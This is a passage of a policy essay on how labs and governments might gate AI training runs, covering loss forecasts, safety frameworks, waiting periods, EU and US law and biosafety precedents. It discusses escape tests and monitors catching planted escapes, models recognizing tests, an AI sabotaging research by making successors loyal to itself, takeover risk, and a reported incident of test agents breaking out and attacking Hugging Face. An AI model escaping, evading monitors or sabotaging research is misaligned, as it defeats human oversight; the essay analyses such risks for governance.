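A loss limit can act before training only through a forecast, because nobody can measure the loss of an untrained model. The best-known example of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained models with the same method as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, then fitted a scaling law with an error floor to their losses. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase, a test similar to Pachocki's. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run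 began but used none of the run's results, so in principle it could have made the prediction before training and canceled the run.

That forecast was for a method OpenAI already had working at several sizes. The biologist's layer would be new, and Lourie and colleagues' diverging curves are a reason to distrust long extrapolations from small runs. Suppose the limit is 0.70, and the forecast for the full-scale run is 0.71 with an error of 0.02 either way. The model could finish on either side of the limit. That error equals about eleven months of OpenAI's progress before 2026, or seven weeks at the recent pace. A laboratory can refuse to start a run when the forecast is well past the limit, but it can't settle a close case in advance.

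For close cases it has to measure the loss on each saved copy during training and stop when the score reaches the limit. It would need to leave a margin, because many training plans make smaller adjustments near the end of the run, and the loss then drops quickly. A copy from the middle of the run therefore looks weaker than the model it could become with a little more training.

An outside inspector would find a limit on loss much harder to check than a limit on chips. She can estimate a run's compute from the size of the building and the number of days, but to learn its loss she needs access to the model or has to trust the laboratory's figure. She could use a compute threshold to decide which runs to ask about, but it would have to be low, because a laboratory with a much better design could reach the loss limit in a small run. Even if she stops a run exactly at the limit, the laboratory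 still has the last saved copy of the model, which its engineers can turn into an agent by reinforcement learning without lowering the loss any further.

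## What AI developers' own policies require before training

A developer is better placed than any outsider to stop one of its own training runs, because its staff know the data, the rewards, the forecast loss and whether an AI wrote the design. Most large developers have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which precautions. Such a policy could include a rule for AI-proposed designs, but the rules in the main frameworks depend on what a model can do.

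### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A model at the *High* level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the *Critical* level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during its development as well.

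The framework defines both levels for self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. A later sign would be that OpenAI achieves a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. After three months at four weeks per generation, OpenAI would already have trained about three generations.

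Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a committee of the company's safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and its board can reverse it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may have changed.

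The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing such a model or using it internally on a large scale.

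Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The company now publishes risk reports that cover automated research, among other dangers. Whether a model has reached a threshold can be a matter of opinion. METR, for example, judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the two documents as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one thing to satisfy the law and another "for real".

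In November 2026, Anthropic added a rule of a different kind, a waiting period for new models.

| Policy | Trigger | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model helps each researcher as much as a good engineer would | Before deployment | Leadership, with advice from the safety group; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model can fully automate AI research | During development too | The same |
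| Google DeepMind | Model has sharply accelerated AI progress, or can replace any AI research team | Before release or large-scale internal use | Internal review bodies |
| Anthropic, waiting period | New model advances the frontier | After training, before the model helps with capabilities research | Anthropic |

### When the designer is below every threshold

The biologist's restricted system is quite likely to be below all these thresholds even if it is an excellent designer, because the thresholds for AI research mostly measure how much of a laboratory's work a system can take over. A system that knows only mathematics and science may be of little use for reading a colleague's untidy code, planning a project or running experiments unattended. If the laboratory has a thousand researchers and only the biologist consults the system, the average researcher gets almost no help from it. But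 one answer might contain a layer ten times as efficient as the old design, equal to about two years of ordinary progress if efficiency triples annually.

Google DeepMind's first threshold is better suited to this case because it is based on results. But faster progress would take time to detect, and by then the laboratory would have trained the design. A single large jump also might not count as faster progress if the pace then returned to normal.

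The proposed design is not yet a model, so it has no capabilities to test and triggers no requirements. OpenAI's rule for High models still does not apply when training starts, because that rule concerns deployment. The rule for Critical models could apply, but only if the developer had good reason to expect a Critical model. Forecasts from small runs predict particular abilities poorly, so in practice the developer would have to test copies saved during the run. The first firm requirement therefore applies only once a capable successor at least partly exists.

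From then on, the developer treats the successor like any other model. There are strong reasons to do so. A model that can break into a power company is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI designed it, and a developer with perfect tests for danger would not need to know which. But tests are imperfect, and the origin of a design gives a reviewer information that the tests don't. If an AI proposed the design, perhaps nobody at the laboratory fully understands it. And if people trusted the AI because of its restrictions, they may wrongly extend that trust to a successor that has none.

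A rule that applies only to AI-proposed designs would be hard to word. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of research and development in August 2026 and helped with much of the rest, so requiring special review of every design an AI had touched would cover nearly every design. A workable rule might cover only AI-proposed changes to the architecture, training objective or data. For each change, the team would record which system proposed it, what restrictions that system had, which of those restrictions the successor will lack, and who at the laboratory can explain the change. If nobody can explain it, or if the successor will lack a restriction the laboratory relied on, the training run would need approval from someone outside the team.

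This would take an engineer perhaps an hour per full-scale run, but she could easily evade it by rewriting the restricted system's few pages in her own words and presenting the idea as hers. The laboratory can make evasion harder by logging everything the system writes, so that a reviewer can search the log for similar designs. Such a log is more practical for a restricted system, which has one job and few users, than for a general-purpose assistant that the whole company uses all day.

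None of these requirements covers a successor that starts from an existing model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that it can run more frequently. These tests help if the developer runs them before using the improved model. But if the restricted system proposes a better way to reward an agent, an engineer may try it during routine work, and no framework would require her to report its source.

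### Safety cases for continuing a run

A threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. A safety case requires the developer to show that a training run is acceptably safe before it goes ahead. Safety cases could work well for reinforcement learning, which a laboratory can stop and restart, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

Suppose the laboratory has pretrained a model with the biologist's layer and is now training it as an agent. Each week, the team saves a copy of the model and must justify training it for another week. The team might claim that the model can't break out of the computers it works on, and that monitoring software would detect it if it did.

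To support the first claim, testers give the latest copy 100 good opportunities to break out, and it never does. A model that breaks out 3 percent of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty, and at that rate, a thousand similar opportunities in the coming week would lead to 30 escapes. For the second claim, the team plants 100 fake escapes, and the monitor catches 95. If it also catches 95 percent of real escapes, it would miss one or two of the 30, so the team can't call that safe. With 3,000 clean tests instead of 100, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.1 percent, or one escape in the week, and the chance that the monitor misses it is about 5 percent.

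Even this figure assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in training, and that the escapes that succeed aren't also the hardest to notice. A model that recognizes tests could break both assumptions. The team also needs evidence that another week of training won't change the model much. If its abilities are growing quickly, the team should save and test copies every day.

Before the run, the team should write down what it will do if a claim fails, because after six weeks of expensive training everyone involved will want to continue. If the monitor catches only 60 of the 100 planted escapes, the team can stop the run, improve the monitor and repeat the test on the same copy. If the model breaks out, better monitoring may not be enough, and the team may have to return to an earlier copy and change the rewards.

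A safety case is harder to make for starting a run because there is no saved copy of the model to test. But it has an advantage over a threshold here, because it doesn't need a rule about the design's origin. An auditor who learns that a restricted system proposed the layer can ask for an explanation of it and reject the case without one.

Some people who want slower development dislike the idea. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. He objects that deployment is not the only danger, because a company with poor security could discover a more efficient training method and have it stolen, even if it never builds a dangerous model itself. This objection applies directly to a restricted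 designer, whose product is such a method. Westover also thinks safety cases might stop companies too late, and compares them to a plan to drive toward a cliff and brake near the edge.

His more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve. He expects companies to keep acting dangerously, but with the auditors' approval. The escape tests above have the same weakness, because a team could choose easy tests and describe the results as proof. I think the objection is weaker for a short extension of a run than for a general claim that a finished model is safe, because the extension involves narrower claims and the team can return to a saved copy.

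Westover was writing on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which had been more favorable to the idea in August. The project then preferred a limit on overall risk, which would need more preparation than its simpler proposals but which a company could also adopt voluntarily. As an illustration, it suggested a limit of about 1 percent a month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran this risk for eighteen months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. The project called the figure enormously high and contrasted it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It defended the figure only as an improvement on the 75 percent it assumed for development at full speed.

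### Waiting periods

A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve future ones. It comes closest to a rule about where designs come from, because it limits which AI models can do the designing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now need to slow down enough to steer safely. He wants a legal speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the central passage, in which Amodei describes a spectrum from mundane help, such as writing data-filtering code, to a chain of models that each build the next. Amodei proposes a waiting period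 to draw a line between the two. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay for itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

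In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait. Under this proposal, only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it. The project offered nine months as a best guess and mentioned two alternatives, a ban on any use of AI in AI research and a limit based on a capability score.

How much difference does a wait make? If each model has to design the next, the time from one generation to the next is

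T = design time + training time + wait.

The table gives T in days for four made-up laboratories. It uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, for his proposal and counts nine months as 270 days.

| Design + training | No wait | 14 days | 75 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 + 90 | 270 | 284 | 345 | 540 |
| 30 + 60 | 90 | 104 | 165 | 360 |
| 3 + 17 | 20 | 34 | 95 | 290 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 16 | 77 | 272 |

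At the slowest laboratory, where people still do most of the design work, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only 5 percent to the time each generation takes. At the third, where an AI designs a model in three days and trains it in seventeen, the wait adds 70 percent. At the last, which fine-tunes an existing model, it makes each generation take eight times as long. If each model needs the previous one, a 14-day wait limits development to at most 26 generations a year, a 75-day wait to about five, and a nine-month wait to 1.4, however fast design and training become.

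This explains one of the advantages the AI Futures Project claims for its rule, that it has the largest effect if AI research accelerates quickly. Someone who doubts that this will happen has little to lose by accepting the rule, since they would expect it to hardly slow anything down.

### Why the real delay is smaller

The table overstates the delay, because a laboratory doesn't stop work during the wait. Its people continue, and so do its older models. Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the old model does work that would take the new one w/k days, so the laboratory loses

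w × (1 − 1/k) days.

If the new model is 25 percent faster, a 14-day wait costs less than three days. If it is twice as fast, the wait costs a week. A single upgrade can never cost more than the wait itself, but a long series of small upgrades can. If AI makes research F times as fast in many small steps, and every step has to wait, the total delay is about

w × ln F.

If research speed doubles, the formula gives about ten days for a 14-day wait and 52 days for a 75-day wait. If speed increases tenfold, it gives about a month and nearly six months, respectively. The formula gives figures that are too high when the wait is long compared with the time in which research speeds up, so it doesn't work well for the nine-month rule.

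Lifland used the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of AI progress to estimate the delay to two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

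The delays are about one waiting period for the first milestone and up to two for the second. Under the simple formula, delays of those lengths correspond to research becoming roughly 2.7 and 7.4 times as fast. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middles of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, he also made what he calls the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He considers the 14-day trial worthwhile, partly as practice, but would prefer a wait longer than 90 days.

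The AI Futures Project compared the nine-month rule with limits on how companies divide their computing power. It projected that progress under the rule would be faster than under the limits while models are relatively weak, and slower once they are strong, which is when the project thinks extra time is most useful.

The AI Futures Project points out that a wait also postpones the moment when an AI able to sabotage research can do so, for instance by making the next model loyal to itself. If a model with that ability finished training in January, it could not affect the company's research until October. By then, customers might have used it for months, and some would probably have noticed odd behavior. The project expects models to reach the public before they reach the company's own AI researchers, the reverse of current practice.

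### What a wait leaves open

Amodei's line between mundane help and full self-improvement in fact separates new models from old ones. On day 13, Anthropic's newest model may not fix the code that filters training data for its successor, but on day 15 the waiting period would allow it to design the whole successor, whether or not anyone understood the result. A wait can slow an automated chain of models, but keeping people involved requires something else, such as a comprehension audit.

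A waiting period also limits which AI may propose a design, but not which designs the laboratory may train. A STEM AI that finished training ten months ago is past even the nine-month wait, so it can propose an architecture for an unrestricted agent and the laboratory can start the full-scale run the same day. If the designer is new, the two shorter rules may still not cover it. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A system that knows nothing about people might not meet either description, even if it designs networks better than any other system at the laboratory. The nine-month rule would cover it because that rule applies to any AI that assists with AI research.

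The AI Futures Project's alternative is a limit based on a capability score. If the score came from general tests, the limit would let a restricted designer through, because a system that fails every question about law, history and office work would score low. To catch such a system, the limit would have to use a test of AI research itself.

The words "significantly greater" cause another problem. Suppose a developer must wait whenever a new model scores at least five points more than the last one on some index. The developer could release three updates of three points each without ever waiting, although the third would score nine points more than the original model. The rule should compare each update with the last model that completed the full wait. The second update would then trigger a wait, because it scores six points more than that model.

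A company could also get around the wait through its customers. If it releases a model the day it finishes training, an outside firm can ask the model for a better architecture and publish the answer, which the company's researchers could then read without using the model. The AI Futures Project's wording would prohibit this if it applied to everyone who does AI research, but auditors inside a few large companies could not check what thousands of customers do.

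### The exemption for safety research

Anthropic's trial exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A law would probably also have narrow exceptions for such work, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article otherwise hostile to the plan. One reason for an exemption is that a new model may be the best tool for finding security holes or checking the behavior of other AI systems. Amodei argues that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Without an exemption, a laboratory could use only weaker models to help study its strongest one.

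But safety research often makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, began partly as alignment research. It became the standard way to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Suppose a safety team at the laboratory uses a five-day-old model to look for an architecture whose internal workings are easier to read, and finds one that also needs half as much compute. The team has followed the rule, but a ban on *using* the new model for capabilities research does not clearly prevent another team from adopting the architecture immediately. The laboratory would then get the efficiency gain nine days before the wait ends. It could prevent this by holding all results of exempt work until the wait is over, except those it needs to fix an urgent flaw. That is workable for 14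 days but would be hard to sustain for nine months.

The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests combining the wait with its requirement that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on published safety research. Companies would then do all their safety research within that share, so auditors would only have to check that the results were public.

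A restricted designer would have less use for the exemption, because a STEM AI can't help align other systems to people. It could do some relevant mathematics, such as working out how to read a network's internal computations, but a request for a faster sequence model would be hard to pass off as safety research.

For now, Anthropic alone decides which work falls on which side of its line. The blog Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge this, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. The blogger runs coding agents every day under a file of written rules, and one agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters. He compares the 14-day promise to such a file and prefers limits that software enforces.

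Software could enforce much of this requirement. A company already controls which accounts can use an unreleased model, so it could block its capabilities researchers' accounts until day 15 and give the safety team access through a separate system that records every request. METR's staff, who already have access to internal data at Anthropic, could read those records. They would know from the records that the search for a more readable architecture had taken place, but they would still have to decide whether it was safety research.

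## Approval by regulators and review boards

A developer can change its own rules for training, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A rule that the company's leaders can't waive has to come from an outside regulator or review board. By December 2026, several governments required developers to report on their most powerful models, but none of the main laws in Europe or the United States required permission to train one.

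### Notification, disclosure, audit and permission

In a *notification*, a company tells a particular authority that something is happening or about to happen. *Disclosure* means putting information about risks and precautions on record, often in public. In an *audit*, an independent party checks whether the company does what it claims. If *permission* is required, the company may not proceed until a named body agrees.

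Only a requirement to get permission stops a training run by itself, but a law can also make a run wait for a notice period or an audit. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. A company can't list its shares on an American stock exchange without audited accounts. A law could likewise require developers to give 30 days' notice of a full-scale run, or forbid them to start without an auditor's report. Without such a law, officials who receive a notice about the biologist's layer can't use it to stop the run.

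### Europe's duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act can require a company to notify regulators about a model before training begins. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, the company that develops and markets the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the two weeks can also start when "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, explains that a company allocates computing power well before a large run, so it knows early that the run will pass the threshold.

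If a company decides on March 1 to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a run that starts on March 20, its notice is due by March 15, five days before the run. If the run starts on March 2 instead, the company can give notice as late as 13 days after training begins.

The Commission can't refuse the run in either case. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission disagrees, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. It can also demand information, test a model, and restrict it or recall it from the European market, but these powers are mainly useful once a model exists.

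The Act covers internal use only in part. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and one of its explanatory notes exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify it when they are *developing* a model with systemic risk, and a provider's duties include managing risks that arise during development. A laboratory that plans to sell the successor in Europe therefore has to consider its safety during training, but a laboratory that uses the successor only internally, to design the next model, may have no obligations under the Act.

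The Act also excludes AI models developed and used solely for scientific research, "including their output". The biologist's restricted designer arguably fits this description, and its output would be the proposed design. The successor would not be exempt if the laboratory sold it.

The Act also does little about successors built from someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning in the earlier example used about 1/750 of the original training compute.

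### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send state officials a summary of any catastrophic risk they find from their internal use of such models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is very similar. The version New York's legislature first passed would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped this ban when they rewrote the act to match California's. Illinois lawmakers passed a third measure, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups all three as transparency legislation.

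Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use and mention loss of control over models. He adds that neither law provides a way to verify that a company follows its own plans. Companies' risk reports may still become easier to compare, because IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard meant to satisfy three legal frameworks.

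The California law could make a company's own gate legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If a laboratory's framework said that no full-scale run may use an AI-proposed design without outside approval, an unapproved run would break the law. But the laboratory could change the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

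The full-scale run from the earlier examples falls below all of these thresholds. It uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 40 percent below Europe's threshold and 6 percent of California's. A successor with none of its designer's restrictions could therefore finish training without any official learning of it.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, describes a policy of working collaboratively with the private sector (ETO AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). Under the order, the government asks for access to advanced models about a month before release, while an earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month before release is long after training. The details of the review were still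 confidential in September, when a group of advocates complained about this in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor the abilities and alignment of their models "during training and deployment", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Under the accord, an internal team at each company checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

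Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the agreement voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its evaluator and what that evaluator examines. If the evaluator of the biologist's laboratory reported that nobody there understood the new layer, the board committee could stop the run, but the accord would not require it to.

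| Arrangement | Kind of duty | What the developer does | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, with further duties for marketed models | Gives notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Demand information, fine, restrict or recall a model |
| California and New York laws | Disclosure | Publishes a framework and reports on risks, including those from internal use | Fine |
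| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary early access | Lets the government examine a model about a month before release | Examine the model and advise |
| White House accord | Voluntary audit | Monitors training, hires an outside evaluator, reports to a board committee | Nothing |

### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic's position on permission changed during 2026. Amodei's June essay compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that a government agency or an authorized private organization test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but a company could still train any model it liked. Anthropic (2026) set this out in a policy framework whose coverage would depend on models' capabilities and on revenue and spending thresholds.

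In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill with a narrower power. The government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophic risk with almost the same figures, but uses them only to determine what a company has to report. If the government used these figures to decide whether to block a training run, someone would have to estimate, before the model was trained, how many deaths it could cause.

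Amodei's November essay proposes requiring companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that follow the new rules would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

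An untrained model has no capabilities to test, so the government would have to rely on a forecast, wait until training produces a saved copy, or judge the developer by its latest finished model and forbid the next run until that model's safeguards are good enough. I think the last option would be the easiest to apply before training, because the government would have a real model to test. But it would work badly for a restricted designer. If the laboratory's only finished model is a system that knows nothing about people, that system might pass every test, and the laboratory could then train the agent the system had designed.

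Amodei's critics disagree about what should replace his plan. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says the one federal bill the company has supported would have done none of what the essay proposes, and he wants someone to write a strong bill so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

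Congress had passed no such legislation by the end of November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, may pass a bill even if the White House does not welcome it.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

A regulator can block a run only if it knows about it. Amodei's proposed law would therefore also place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator could learn far more than a regulator could from a form, because the evaluator could see the request for ten thousand chips, look up the restricted system's answer in the log, and ask the engineers what the layer does.

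Anthropic voluntarily made this commitment in September, and OpenAI followed. In thezvi's view, the commitment was excellent, but neither company has fully kept it. He notes that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and that protecting them makes real employee-like access expensive and annoying. A restricted designer produces the kind of information a company most wants to protect. Evaluators who see the company's safety tests but not its new architectures will learn about the biologist's layer only after a model uses it.

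Evaluators also can't stop a training run by themselves. METR's staff, for example, had no authority over Anthropic's runs. An evaluator alarmed by a run could warn the company's leaders, and resign if they ignored the warning. Evaluators could be part of a gate only if the law let them report to an agency that can act within days and protected them from retaliation by the company.

### The case against regulators as gatekeepers

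Ball opposes licensing, and he has thought about automated AI research more than most others who oppose it. In his February essay, he argued that officials could not then write standards that would improve on what developers already do, and that trying would probably make safety worse. He also argued that advanced AI will soon change which standards are possible and desirable, so an early rule could fix the wrong ones in law. He concluded that the best available option was to trust the laboratories, though not blindly.

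In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball adds two objections to a licensing agency like the one for drugs. He doubts any single body could handle all the risks of a general-purpose technology, because they are so varied. He also argues that such an agency would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology and would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents.

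He prefers private organizations that check whether developers keep their word, and compares them to financial auditors. Auditors work to standards that a private nonprofit writes under a government regulator's supervision, and he estimates that their fees average less than 0.1 percent of a company's revenue. Without them, the public would have to take a company's word for its income. He thinks the public is in that position with AI now. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under California's law, people could only argue online about whether the company had followed its own policy.

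Other writers worry about who would hold the power. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone writes, and fears that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Hatheway (2026), writing about an early version of the federal review in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, feared that the reviewed companies would help design it. After Amodei's June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

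Events since February have weakened Ball's case for trusting the laboratories. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated computers and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that a rule about release would not have helped, because the public had no access to the models involved in such incidents. They describe inadequate controls that the researchers could have improved with methods available at the time. They also think no company will slow down alone if doing so might cause it a permanent loss. This is a strong argument for regulating how companies run experiments, but weaker evidence for requiring approval of *designs*, since nothing about an architecture caused the attack.

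Ball's point about knowledge is harder to answer. An official judging whether a successor will be dangerous would need predictions that even the laboratory can't make. But an agency could ask the easier questions suggested earlier for a laboratory's own records, such as who can explain the layer, and refuse permission until it had answers. It wouldn't need to know what a good layer looks like. Ball's alternative doesn't avoid the problem, because private auditors need standards too. Accountants largely agree on what accurate accounts are, but thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

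Amodei tries to limit misuse by restricting the blocking power to the four named risks and adding protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. An agency would find it harder to punish a company for its politics if it had to publish its reasons and a court could quickly overturn its decisions. The present arrangement also concentrates power. Hatheway notes that a few executives already make decisions that affect everyone, and that a system that depends on who runs a company is not a safety regime. The choice depends partly on whose mistakes are easier to correct, and a regulator that wrongly refuses a training run can allow it a month later.

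### Biosafety committees

Biology is a closer precedent than aviation for requiring approval before training. For fifty years, American biologists have needed approval for some experiments before they make anything, whereas an airplane manufacturer can build a prototype without a license and needs one only to fly it and sell the finished airplane.

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research, which used new methods to combine genes from different organisms. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued the rules now called the NIH Guidelines. If an institution receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research, the rules cover all its research of this kind, including privately funded projects. Each institution sets up an *institutional biosafety committee* with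 at least five members. At least two of them represent the surrounding community and must have no other connection to the institution.

The Guidelines sort experiments by how dangerous they are likely to be.

| Experiment | Who must agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a gene for a toxin that kills at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight | NIH and the committee | Before work starts |
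| Adding genes to microbes that cause human disease | The committee | Before work starts |
| Many experiments with harmless organisms | Nobody, but the committee receives notice | As work starts |
| Listed low-risk work, such as most cloning in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Nobody | |

Together, the committees review thousands of projects a year, although NIH publishes no national total. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding. NIH loosened the rules in stages from the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. This partly answers Ball, because scientists wrote the first rules when they knew little about the risks and revised them as they learned.

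A laboratory could sort training runs in a similar way. Proxy runs would need no approval, and the 7-billion-parameter test would require only notice. A committee with two outside members would have to approve the full-scale run. If the successor lacked a restriction that the laboratory relied on, an outside agency would also have to approve the run.

Critics have found that some biosafety committees barely functioned. In 2004, the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked hundreds of them for the minutes of their meetings, which institutions had to supply on request. It reported that many committees rarely met or could not produce meaningful records. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post new minutes publicly. This improvement costs little, and AI companies could copy it after removing trade secrets.

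A committee can also do its job without other interested institutions knowing about the work. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an early strain of the virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while the early strain killed all the mice infected with it. The university's committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. The federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's research learned of the experiment from the published draft and said the university should have informed it first. The university replied that it had not used the institute's money for the experiment.

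### Federal review of enhanced pathogens

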